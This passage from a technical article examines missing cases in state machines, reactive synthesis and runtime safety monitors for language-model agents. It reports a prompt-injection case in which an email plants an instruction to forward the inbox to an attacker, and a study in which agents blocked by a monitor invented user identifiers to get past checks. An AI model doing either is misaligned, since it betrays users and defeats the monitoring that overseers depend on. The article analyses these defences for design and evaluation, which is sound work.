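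Engineers who already have a list of safety requirements can start checking them before the model is finished. Pellen and colleagues used 77 models of real protocols and controllers to compare checking requirements against only the final model with checking them against every intermediate version. Checking every version needed an average of 3.4 percent as many queries to find a violation. One controller had 3,966 states, but intermediate models averaging 29 states were enough to show that it violated five of its 17 requirements.

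### A pair is unreachable only in a given environment

All these methods depend on assumptions about what the environment can send. Brand and Zafiropulo's model assumes that every message arrives once and in order. If a network delivers "done" twice, the second copy reaches the user in Ready, and the pair of Ready and "done" was one of the six "impossible" ones. Zafiropulo and colleagues model an unreliable channel as an extra process that can pass on, corrupt or lose a message. The search then covers these failures, but only those the designer has thought of.

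The elevator's ghost machines have the same weakness. The search finds no run in which a closed door signals that it has opened, because the ghost door never malfunctions. A real door with a faulty sensor might send this signal, and the controller has no rule for it. In the USB project, the engineers restricted some of the ghost machines to keep the search manageable. Each restriction was an assumption about hardware or other software. The compiler removed the ghost machines, along with these assumptions, from the finished driver.

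A small change in timing can make a pair reachable. Suppose the pausing agent's console disables the start button whenever the agent is paused, and faults occur only during work. If the model updates the console at the instant the agent pauses, Paused+start is unreachable. On a real network, the agent has to send the console a message, and after a fault the operator may press start before that message arrives. The start signal then reaches a paused agent that has no rule for it. A closed policy can fail in the same way when its model leaves out delays.

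A designer can reduce the risk by letting the environment do more, but the search then takes longer and reports more pairs that would never occur in practice. In the extreme case, where the environment can send anything at any time, every missing pair in a reachable state is reachable too, and the search reports all four of the pausing agent's gaps, just as a local check does.

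## Can missing cases be ruled out while the specification is written?

The checks described so far examine an existing specification, except for Zafiropulo's production rules, which add receptions while a designer builds a protocol. Two other approaches also produce a total machine from the start. In some programming languages, the compiler rejects a function that lacks a case, so the author has to write every response. In *reactive synthesis*, the author writes requirements, and a program computes every response or reports that no machine can meet them.

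### The pausing agent as a function on two types

In OCaml, an author can define the pausing agent's states and observations as types and write its rules as a function that matches on both:

```ocaml
type state = Idle | Working | Paused
type observation = Start | Stop | Resume | Fault
type action = Work | Halt | Wait

let step q o = match q, o with
  | Idle,    Start  -> Work, Working
  | Idle,    Stop   -> Wait, Paused
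  | Working, Start  -> Work, Working
  | Working, Stop   -> Halt, Paused
  | Working, Resume -> Work, Working
  | Working, Fault  -> Halt, Paused
  | Paused,  Stop   -> Wait, Paused
  | Paused,  Resume -> Work, Working
```

Every rule has to return both an action and a next state, so a half-written rule would not compile.

The compiler checks for missing cases with an algorithm that *Warnings for pattern matching* (Maranget, 2007) describes and proves correct. It treats the left-hand sides of the rules as a matrix of patterns, here with eight rows and two columns. A new row is *useful* if it matches some value that no existing row matches. The underscore, or *wildcard*, matches everything, so the rules cover every pair exactly when the row "_, _" is not useful. *The Algebra of Patterns (Extended Version)* (2025) still defines exhaustiveness this way.

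To find out whether the wildcard row is useful, the algorithm takes the columns one at a time:

1. If the first column contains every constructor of its type, the algorithm makes a smaller matrix for each constructor. This step, called *specialisation*, keeps the rows that start with that constructor or with a wildcard, and removes the first column. The wildcard row is useful if it is useful for at least one of the smaller matrices.
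2. If the first column lacks a constructor, the algorithm keeps only the rows that start with a wildcard, since no other row could match the absent constructor, and removes the column.
3. When no columns remain, the wildcard row is useful if no rows remain either.

The first column of the pausing agent's matrix contains all three states, so the algorithm specialises by each of them:

| State | Rows that remain | Absent constructors | Is the wildcard row useful? |
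|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Start, Stop | Resume, Fault | yes |
| Working | Start, Stop, Resume, Fault | none | no |
| Paused | Stop, Resume | Start, Fault | yes |

For Idle, two observations are missing and no row has a wildcard. The second step therefore leaves no rows and no columns, so the wildcard row is useful. For Working, the algorithm specialises again by each observation. One row remains each time, so the wildcard row matches nothing new.

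A second version of the algorithm also builds an example of what is missing. It stops at the first example it finds, which for the pausing agent can be "Idle, (Resume | Fault)". After the author writes rules for those two pairs and recompiles, it returns the remaining two, "Paused, (Start | Fault)". Maranget chose not to list every missing case at once because some types, such as integers, have too many values, and because programmers can see the rest by recompiling. The Haskell compiler GHC gave several examples at the time, but it took exponential time on three of his four families of test programs.

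The same test finds rules that never apply, because such a rule is not useful given the rules above it. If the author puts "Paused, _" above "Paused, Resume", the compiler warns about the second rule. The compiler gives no warning if the second rule is "_, Resume", as in the earlier example of two broad rules, because that rule still applies in Idle and Working.

The problem is NP-complete, so some matrices may take exponential time to check. The hard ones have many wildcards, because specialisation copies a row that starts with a wildcard into every smaller matrix. In practice the check is fast, and it added less than 3 percent to the compilation time when Maranget compiled three large programs, including the OCaml compiler.

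Coverage checking is weak on numeric conditions. In *Formalization of Coverage Checking in Agda*, Takimoto, Moriguchi and Watanabe prove that Maranget's algorithm is correct and always finishes, but only for simple patterns without extra conditions. They note that most programs use only simple patterns. If the rule for Working+start has one condition for a battery level of at least 20 percent and another for a level below that, OCaml's compiler falsely warns of a missing case because it doesn't analyse the conditions. The easiest way to remove the warning is to replace the second condition with a catch-all, but that would also hide a case that really was missing.

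### Coverage and termination in Agda and Idris

OCaml normally only warns about a missing case. Agda, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs, rejects the definition, because a function can serve as a proof, and a case missing from the function would also be missing from the proof. Agda's *Coverage Checking* explains that a function of several arguments must cover every combination of constructors. For example, a function that compares two traffic lights needs nine clauses, or four if the last is a catch-all. Agda also has an option that requires authors to label all catch-alls so that reviewers can find them.

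Idris, a related language, also rejects missing cases. If a function handles an optional value only when it is present, Idris' *Types and Functions* gives the error as "fromMaybe is not covering. Missing cases: fromMaybe Nothing". Marking a function `partial` turns off the check for that function, and the program then fails if the missing case occurs. Authors can also write a named *hole*, such as `?idleFault`, in place of a response. The pair then has a clause, and the undecided response can be found by searching for its name.

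These languages can also exclude some pairs through their types. In Agda, the type of a list can include its length, so a function that returns the first element can require a length of at least one and omit the clause for the empty list. The author of the pausing agent could similarly define a separate type of observation for each state and leave "resume" out of the type for Idle. But the code that reads the console would then have to produce an observation of the right type, so its author would still have to decide what to do if a resume signal arrived in Idle. Types this expressive also make the check harder. *GADTs and Exhaustiveness* (2017) notes that coverage is undecidable in general for dependent types, which can refer to values such as a list's length.

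A function can cover every case and still fail to return. Suppose the author wants the agent to respond to a fault in Idle as it does in Paused, and a colleague, working on Paused, has the opposite idea:

```idris
step Idle   Fault = step Paused Fault
step Paused Fault = step Idle   Fault
```

Both pairs of state and fault have a clause, so a coverage check passes. But when a fault arrives in either state, the two clauses call each other forever, and the agent never responds to the fault or to anything after it.

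Agda checks termination separately. According to Agda's *Termination Checking*, the checker accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the arguments get smaller, as when a function on lists calls itself on the rest of the list. Neither argument gets smaller here, so Agda would reject the equivalent definition. Idris requires only coverage by default, and an author who also wants termination has to ask for *total* functions. No program can decide for every function whether it terminates, so the Idris checker is conservative and rejects some functions that do terminate, according to Idris' *Theorem Proving*.

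An agent's main loop is supposed to run forever, so termination is a requirement on each step rather than on the whole program.

### Realizable and unrealizable requirements

Reactive synthesis goes back to a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1957, which is to take a requirement on sequences of inputs and outputs and construct a machine that satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. A requirement is *realizable* if such a machine exists. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved the problem by treating it as a game in which, each round, the environment picks an input and the system picks an output. The system wins if the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the requirement, so a requirement is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy. Whenever the system has a winning strategy, it has one that needs only finite memory, and that strategy is a total finite-state machine.

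Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, gives the example of an arbiter that controls access to a resource shared by two clients. In temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually", the requirements are:

- G ¬(grant₁ ∧ grant₂): the arbiter never grants access to both clients at once.
- G (request₁ → F grant₁), and likewise for client 2: it eventually grants every request.

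These requirements are realizable. Finkbeiner shows a five-state machine that keeps track of requests, but points out that a much simpler two-state machine also works. It ignores the requests and grants access to the two clients in turn. There are four possible inputs, and the machine responds correctly in all eight combinations of state and input. It also grants access to clients that haven't requested it, which the requirements don't forbid.

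Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* gives an example of an unrealizable specification, in which a coffee machine has two rules. If someone presses start, the machine brews for the next two cycles and then produces coffee. If someone presses power off, brewing stops immediately and permanently. If a user presses start and then power off one cycle later, the machine cannot obey both rules. A coverage check on a table of responses would not reveal this conflict, because an author could fill in the entry for "brewing, power off" with either response.

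Synthesis tools report which of the two outcomes applies. Spot's ltlsynt tool prints "REALIZABLE" or "UNREALIZABLE". If the requirement is realizable, it also outputs a circuit. For an unrealizable requirement, some tools produce a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to make every possible machine violate the requirement.

Synthesizing a controller from a temporal logic formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Many tools therefore use GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of possible combinations of variable values. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, wrote seven assumptions and 12 guarantees for a robot forklift. In about two seconds, their tool built a controller with 3,412 states, which would be tedious to write by hand.

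### When an assumption fails

Few useful requirements are realizable in every environment, so specification writers usually put them in the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, then the guarantees hold". This implication is false only when the assumptions hold and a guarantee does not. Once the environment has irreparably broken an assumption, the implication is true whatever the system does. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) write in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that the system "can then behave arbitrarily".

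For example, a flight control system may be required to work correctly only when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the specification allows the system to stop serving all of them. Similarly, an arbiter may be required to grant each of two requests immediately but never both at once, on the assumption that they never arrive together. If they ever do, the specification allows the arbiter to ignore every later request. A synthesis program designed to produce a small circuit may use this freedom, as circuit design tools do with don't-cares.

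Suppose the pausing agent's author gives a synthesis program the eight written rules and the two safety rules (no work after a stop or a fault until a resume). If the program adds no states, it must return one of the 72 safe completions. If the author adds the assumption that faults occur only in Working, a fault in Idle or Paused breaks that assumption, so those two pairs each have nine acceptable responses instead of two. This raises the number of acceptable completions to 9 × 9 × 2 × 9 = 1,458, and in 486 of them a paused agent responds to a fault by working. If the program may add states, the agent could also respond to a fault in Idle or Paused by moving to a new state in which it works forever and ignores every stop signal.

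The machine is still total, so it would pass any coverage check. But the pair of Paused and a fault is a gap, because nobody chose how the machine responds to it.

In this example the author can fix the problem by deleting the assumption, because the requirements are realizable without it. The author could discover this by rerunning the program without each assumption in turn. Bloem and colleagues expect deleting an assumption to work only rarely, since engineers usually add assumptions because they need them.

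An assumption can release the machine from its two safety rules only if it can fail at a particular moment, as "faults occur only in Working" can. If the author instead assumes that the operator presses resume infinitely often, no finite run can break the assumption, because the operator might still press it later. The machine must therefore always obey the two rules.

### Machines that break the assumption themselves

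A synthesized machine may also satisfy the formula by causing an assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. The robot can keep a door from ever opening by standing next to it, and then it doesn't have to clean anything. Maoz and Ringert's forklift sometimes stopped permanently because it could force an assumption to fail.

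*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for the problem before and after synthesis. Before synthesis, a tool replaces the guarantees with one that is impossible to satisfy. If the system can still win, it can make an assumption fail. After synthesis, another program searches the controller for deadlocks and for cycles from which it can no longer reach its goal. The software refuses to install a controller if this search finds a defect. In tests on four applications, including a quadcopter, some realizable requirements produced controllers with such cycles.

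*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) changes the synthesis method to exclude strategies that prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it. This stops the robot from blocking the door, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do if the door is stuck.

### Robust synthesis

*Robust synthesis* aims to produce machines that behave reasonably after an assumption fails. One early version, *k-resilience*, requires the guarantees to hold despite up to *k* violations of the assumptions, provided that the system then gets a long enough period without violations to recover.

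Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, instead require small violations of an assumption to cause only small violations of a guarantee. They give formulas five truth values instead of two. For an assumption and a guarantee that should each hold at every step, the implication is fully true if the guarantee does at least as well as the assumption:

| If the assumption holds at… | the guarantee must hold at… |
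|---|---|
| every step | every step |
| all but finitely many steps | all but finitely many steps |
| infinitely many steps | infinitely many steps |
| at least one step | at least one step |
| no step | no requirement |

Under this rule, a single fault during a pause no longer allows the agent to ignore stop signals forever. But "finitely many" has no upper limit, so the agent could still ignore the next thousand stop signals. The rule may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but it is too weak for an emergency stop.

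A machine that meets the required truth value in the worst case also need not do better when the environment allows it. In *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022) add monitors that detect when a better result has become possible, and the machine then changes its strategy. They prove that computing such strategies is asymptotically no harder than ordinary synthesis from temporal logic.

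*Best-effort* strategies do something similar for tasks that end. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains, such a strategy always exists, and at each point it does one of three things:

- If the agent can make sure of reaching the goal, it does so.
- If reaching the goal depends on the environment, it acts so that it will succeed if the environment cooperates.
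- If the goal has become impossible, it takes any action that is possible at that point.

The third case leaves a smaller version of the original gap, because an agent that can no longer finish its task may do anything physically possible unless the author has given it another goal. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) lets authors list several weighted objectives and computes a strategy that achieves as much total value as possible. An author could give "stay halted after a fault" a large weight, so that it still counts after the main task has failed.

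In case some assumptions fail, Krishna and colleagues compute a separate strategy in advance for every subset of the assumptions. A cleaning robot that assumes each of ten doors will keep opening would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. While the robot runs, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot increasingly uses the strategy for those doors. The researchers prove that it eventually settles on the best strategy, as long as nobody is operating the doors to thwart it. In their tests this took a few hundred steps. The method covers only assumptions that something keeps happening, so it would not help with an unexpected fault.

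Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, change the specification after observing a violation. In their example, an arbiter must not grant access while someone has locked it, and the original specification assumes that nobody ever will. When someone does lock it, an earlier repair method deletes both the assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. The new specification is realizable, but it allows the arbiter to ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption to "the arbiter is always eventually unlocked", which keeps every guarantee. They found repairs that kept all the original guarantees in each of their five case studies. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to make similar repairs to robot controllers. Such methods cannot help with the first violation, because the old controller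 has to handle it before anyone repairs the specification.

Bloem and colleagues describe another option, a controller that compares the environment's behaviour with a counterstrategy and alerts a human operator some steps before the controller might fail. This suits an autopilot with a pilot on board, but someone still has to specify what the controller does until the pilot takes over.

### What the author supplies and which gaps survive

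| | Exhaustiveness checking | Reactive synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes | the states, the observations and every response | the inputs, the outputs, the assumptions and the guarantees |
| The program supplies | a list of missing cases | the states and every response |
| Safety rules | not part of the check | enforced while the assumptions hold |
| Surviving gaps | cases absorbed by a catch-all | responses after an assumption fails, and responses that the guarantees leave open |

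Synthesis is much better than a compiler at ruling out wrong responses, such as starting work when a fault occurs, provided the author has thought of the right requirements. A compiler accepts any response of the right type.

Exhaustiveness checking is better than synthesis at drawing attention to new cases, such as a low-battery observation, as long as there is no catch-all case. If the author adds a low-battery input to the synthesis program but no requirement that mentions it, the requirements are still realizable, so the program chooses a response for each state and reports success without flagging the missing requirement.

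## What counts as complete when a language model chooses the action?

An agent built on a language model usually chooses actions without a table of responses. A program describes the current situation in a prompt, the model returns text, and the program turns that text into an action. The agent can still have missing cases even though the model returns some text for every prompt, because the text may not name an action, or may name one that nobody has decided is right.

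### The encoder, the model and the parser

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as three functions:

- The *encoder* *I* turns a state *s* into a prompt.
- The language model *f* turns the prompt into another piece of text.
- The *parser* *O* turns that text into an action. (*O* is a function here, not the set of observations.)

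Together they form the policy *π*(*s*) = *O*(*f*(*I*(*s*))).

Gross and colleagues define *f* as a total function that returns a finite text for every prompt. They fix the random seeds so the same prompt always gets the same answer. A template can produce a prompt for any state, so whether *π* is total depends on the parser. If the text corresponds to a valid action, the parser returns that action. Otherwise, it either returns a predefined default action, which makes *π* total, or raises an error, which leaves *π* undefined in that state.

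Suppose a language model runs the pausing agent, and a fault occurs during a pause. The parser can turn the answer "wait" into an action, but not "I would check the sensor first". If the parser defaults to waiting when it can't interpret an answer, the agent waits in both cases, and a log of its actions won't show whether the model chose to wait. A parser that only searches for keywords can also extract the wrong action, such as "work" from "I should not work yet".

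A developer could query the model about all 12 pairs and record its actions in a table. The table would have an action for every pair, as would a state machine learned from running code, but all 12 pairs could still be gaps.

Treating *f* as total also leaves out the case where the model returns no output. A request to a real model can time out, and the parser then has no text to interpret, so the developer needs a separate rule for that case.

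### What a verified probability describes

Gross and colleagues built a tool that checks such policies in simulated tasks. Each task is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and gives the probability of each next state after each action. The tool works as follows:

1. Starting from the initial state, it writes the prompt, queries the model and parses the answer.
2. It adds every state to which the chosen action can lead.
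3. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left.
4. A model checker called Storm then calculates the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

The tool therefore never queries the model about states that the policy cannot reach.

In one task, a taxi must avoid running out of fuel. The table shows the results for five small language models and for a policy trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

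| Policy | Probability of running out of fuel | States checked | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| gemma3:4b | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| gemma3n:e4b | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| llama3.2:3b | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| mistral:v0.3-7b | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 252 | – |

These models were small even in 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The first row is useful because it includes two invalid answers. Gross and colleagues report that the parser fell back on defaults when it could not extract a valid action, so the taxi presumably took a default action both times.

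For this row, Storm checked a model with six states and six transitions. Every state needs at least one transition, so each has exactly one, and the taxi follows a single path that ends in a loop. A different default could have sent the taxi down another path, through states that the tool never built. The probability of 0 therefore describes the language model and the default together. Gross and colleagues say they verify the language model together with the encoder and the parser, but they do not name the default or separate its contribution from the language model's.

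An engineer could separate them by repeating the check with each of the taxi's six actions as the default. If the probability were 0 every time, the choice of a fixed default would not matter. A stricter check would allow any of the six actions after an invalid answer and calculate the worst-case probability. This would treat the two states as entries that someone still has to define.

In another task, the language model trades shares and has to avoid bankruptcy, defined as having neither money nor shares. The prompt offers the actions BUY, SELL and HOLD and includes the rule that any illegal choice counts as HOLD. BUY, for example, is illegal when the trader can't afford a share. The checked model contains HOLD in either case, so it doesn't show whether the language model chose to hold or made an illegal choice. Holding presumably changes neither the money nor the shares, so this default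 cannot itself bankrupt the trader and may make a poor trader look safer.

The third task is to cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole. The agent slips sideways on two moves out of three. It had a 96 to 98 percent chance of falling in under four of the language models, but a 0 percent chance under Mistral. The Markov model checked for Mistral has four states and ten transitions, which fits a policy that always answers UP. Under that policy, the agent slides back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes, and never reaches the goal. The result covers four of the 16 cells and, like any result about a closed policy, doesn't show what Mistral would answer in the others.

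### When no rule matches a tool call

Agents based on language models often act by calling tools, such as a program that sends email. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the most mature way to enforce safety is runtime monitoring, in which a separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out. Many monitors use written rules, which can't name every possible call, so these monitors need a default for calls that match no rule.

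*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that allows any call to which no rule applies. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, before any money transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the monitor requires the user's approval. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a predefined action instead, or make the language model reconsider. An agent that also had a tool for buying gift cards could use it to send money to a stranger without triggering the rule about transfers.

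When no rule matches an action, the action may be safe, or it may be one that nobody thought of, and the monitor's output alone cannot establish which. Wang and colleagues had to tell these cases apart when they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, one of which concerned code with a missing default case. The agent tried to run 28 programs in that category, and no rule matched any of them. The researchers inspected the programs and found that none contained the flaw, so the monitor had correctly allowed them.

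In a further test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, which caught 87 percent of the risky code. Some risky code was missed because a rule named particular sensitive files and did not cover similar ones. If programs are allowed by default, every such omission lets a risky program run.

A single rule can change the default for one kind of action from allowed to forbidden. In tests with a household robot, one AgentSpec rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not listed as safe to get wet. The rule protects a laptop even if its author never thought of laptops, and it prevented 96 risky scenarios. With a full set of handwritten rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 percent.

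*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to every tool. A Progent policy lists allowed and forbidden calls, with conditions on their arguments. The monitor checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent then normally receives an error message and continues with its task, but a policy can also stop the agent or ask the user.

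In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list, which requires it to read emails and post a summary on Slack. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call even if nobody foresaw this attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, Progent reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

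Blocking by default does not help when an allowing rule is too broad. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the version of Progent in which a language model writes a policy for each request, using AgentDojo's banking tasks and a different model from Shi and colleagues. With Progent, 5.6 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 46.5 percent without it. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks exploited two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy derived from it could not restrict payments to the right account. The attacker's account number matched an allowing rule, so the default did not apply. The policies were also too narrow for some legitimate work. Without any attack, the agent completed 62.5 percent of its tasks with Progent, down from 79.2 percent without it.

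Blocking a call also does not determine the agent's next action, because the agent receives the refusal as a new observation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the checks. The survey gives this evidence its lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of two models.

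### Unknown facts and combined policies

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, turns a company's written policy into two kinds of rule. A *forbidden* rule blocks a call while a condition holds, and a *precondition* rule blocks it until a condition holds. When the monitor lacks the relevant fact, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition rule blocks it.

Suppose an airline does not allow changes to basic economy bookings. The rule "block if the booking is basic economy" permits a change when the monitor doesn't know the fare class, whereas the precondition "block until the monitor has confirmed another fare class" blocks it. The two rules agree whenever the class is known, so a test that always supplies it will not distinguish them. NOMOS prefers preconditions for policies about confirmation and authorisation. In simulated customer service, it reduced the share of state-changing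 calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for an airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for a retailer.

The effect of a default can also change when an organisation combines policies. Progent can apply a general policy first and a task-specific one second. If the general policy explicitly forbids a call, the monitor blocks it. If the call matches no rule in the general policy, Progent treats it as undecided, and the task-specific policy may allow it. A task-specific policy could therefore allow a tool that the general policy's author relied on the default to block.

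*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports a similar omission in access policies written by language models. The models often set the default to "not allowed" but left out the explicit rule needed to refuse a particular request. Compilers and style checkers do not detect the missing rule, so it may go unnoticed until the policy is in use.

### Which uncovered cases the tools can report

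Two other systems check more than individual calls. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's plan before it starts and then monitors its calls. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) has a second language model compare each state-changing call with the policy and the conversation so far. The table compares the five systems.

| System | Default for a call that no rule covers | Checks other than matching calls against rules |
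|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | allow | the syntax of the rules |
| Progent | block | types, overlapping conditions, and whether a new policy permits more than the old one |
| NOMOS | allow | rules that cannot work as written |
| Soteria | allow, or block in a strict mode | dead ends and policy violations in the plan |
| PolicyGuard | allow calls that only read data; the second model judges the rest | whether each state-changing call fits the policy and the conversation |

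*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on the completeness of handwritten policies, which its type and overlap checks do not establish. Progent already uses an SMT solver to compare policies, and it could also use the solver to search for calls that match no rule. The results would be of little use for a policy that blocks by default, because such a policy is meant to leave nearly every possible call unmatched.

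Soteria uses the verifier Dafny to apply the coverage check to each state of a plan, but only for situations that can arise there. For example, a state in a plan for cancelling a flight might continue if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and refuse otherwise. Any state with an else branch like this one passes the check, because the branch covers every remaining case.

He and colleagues also compare their rules with the policy document clause by clause, and confirm that every enforceable rule about a state-changing call has a formal counterpart. This check matters for interpreting their main result, that agents conformed to the specifications in all 207 test tasks. The monitor blocks any call that would break a specification, and "conformance" means that no specification was broken, so an agent could have violated any clause the researchers had missed without lowering the score.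 The improvement in completed tasks, 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, does not have this weakness, because it depends on whether the task had its intended outcome.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a similar review. The reviewer must assign each normative statement in the policy to a workflow step or list it as excluded, with a reason, so that readers can tell deliberate exclusions from oversights.

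In NOMOS, a language model proposes the rules but can use only conditions from a fixed list. If a rule uses any other condition, NOMOS rejects it and records the rejection, which reveals a part of the policy that the system cannot yet enforce. If the model proposed no rule for a clause, NOMOS would have no rejection to record. NOMOS also finds rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them. From the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation", the model derived a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two login tools. NOMOS found structural defects in 36.7 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13.2 percent of the retail ones.

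A set of rules can also cover every tool and still miss a dangerous combination, such as reading a private file and then contacting an outside server. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested rules for such combinations in 20 scenarios. The full set classified every scenario correctly, but accuracy fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether tools behave as declared.

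### The "other" class

An agent that sorts typed messages into finitely many observations needs a catch-all class, often called "other". Suppose the pausing agent accepts such messages while it is working:

| Message | Class | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| "Carry on" | resume | work |
| "Stop now" | stop | halt |
| "There's smoke coming from the motor" | other | halt |
| "Nice work so far" | other | work |

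The author can fill in the new pairs, but Working+other can have only one response. If it is "work", the agent ignores the smoke, and if it is "halt", a compliment stops the agent. Choosing the right entry fixes an ordinary gap, but no entry here is right for both messages, so the author has to change the classes.

A separate class for reports of danger would solve this case, and reading the messages sorted into "other" would suggest further classes. The agent could also ask the sender what they meant, although it has to either work or halt while it waits for a reply. These measures don't catch messages that the program puts in the wrong named class. For example, a program that looks for the word "stop" will treat "Don't stop" as a stop signal.

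An encoder can merge cases in the same way. In Gross and colleagues' taxi task, the state records where the passenger is and whether they are on board, but the prompt gives only the taxi's position and fuel, so the model has to give the same answer with and without a passenger. This may not matter for a question about fuel, but a taxi that had to deliver passengers would need a prompt that included the passenger information.

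A monitor that sees only the pending call may also be unable to tell whether the call is allowed. Suppose an agent may book a flight only after the customer has confirmed the details. The call to the booking tool can be identical before and after the confirmation. If the calls are identical and the customer has confirmed in 70 percent of cases, the monitor's lowest possible error rate is 30 percent, which it achieves by allowing every call.

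Kang and colleagues tested the effect of this loss by hiding the conversation from their second model. In 104 simulations of airline tasks that required making or changing a booking, the model let none of the agent's calls through. Restoring the conversation raised the success rate on these tasks by 26 percentage points.

They also criticise an earlier system that looks for keywords in the conversation, because customers can say the same thing in other words. A list containing "yes" and "confirm" would miss "go ahead" and would accept "yes, but let me check with my wife first".

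A language model that reads the whole conversation can distinguish these answers. In Kang and colleagues' main tests, the full version of PolicyGuard raised the share of airline tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the second model also depends on an encoder and a parser. Its output should contain either PASS or BLOCK, and a developer has to decide what happens to the booking if it contains neither.
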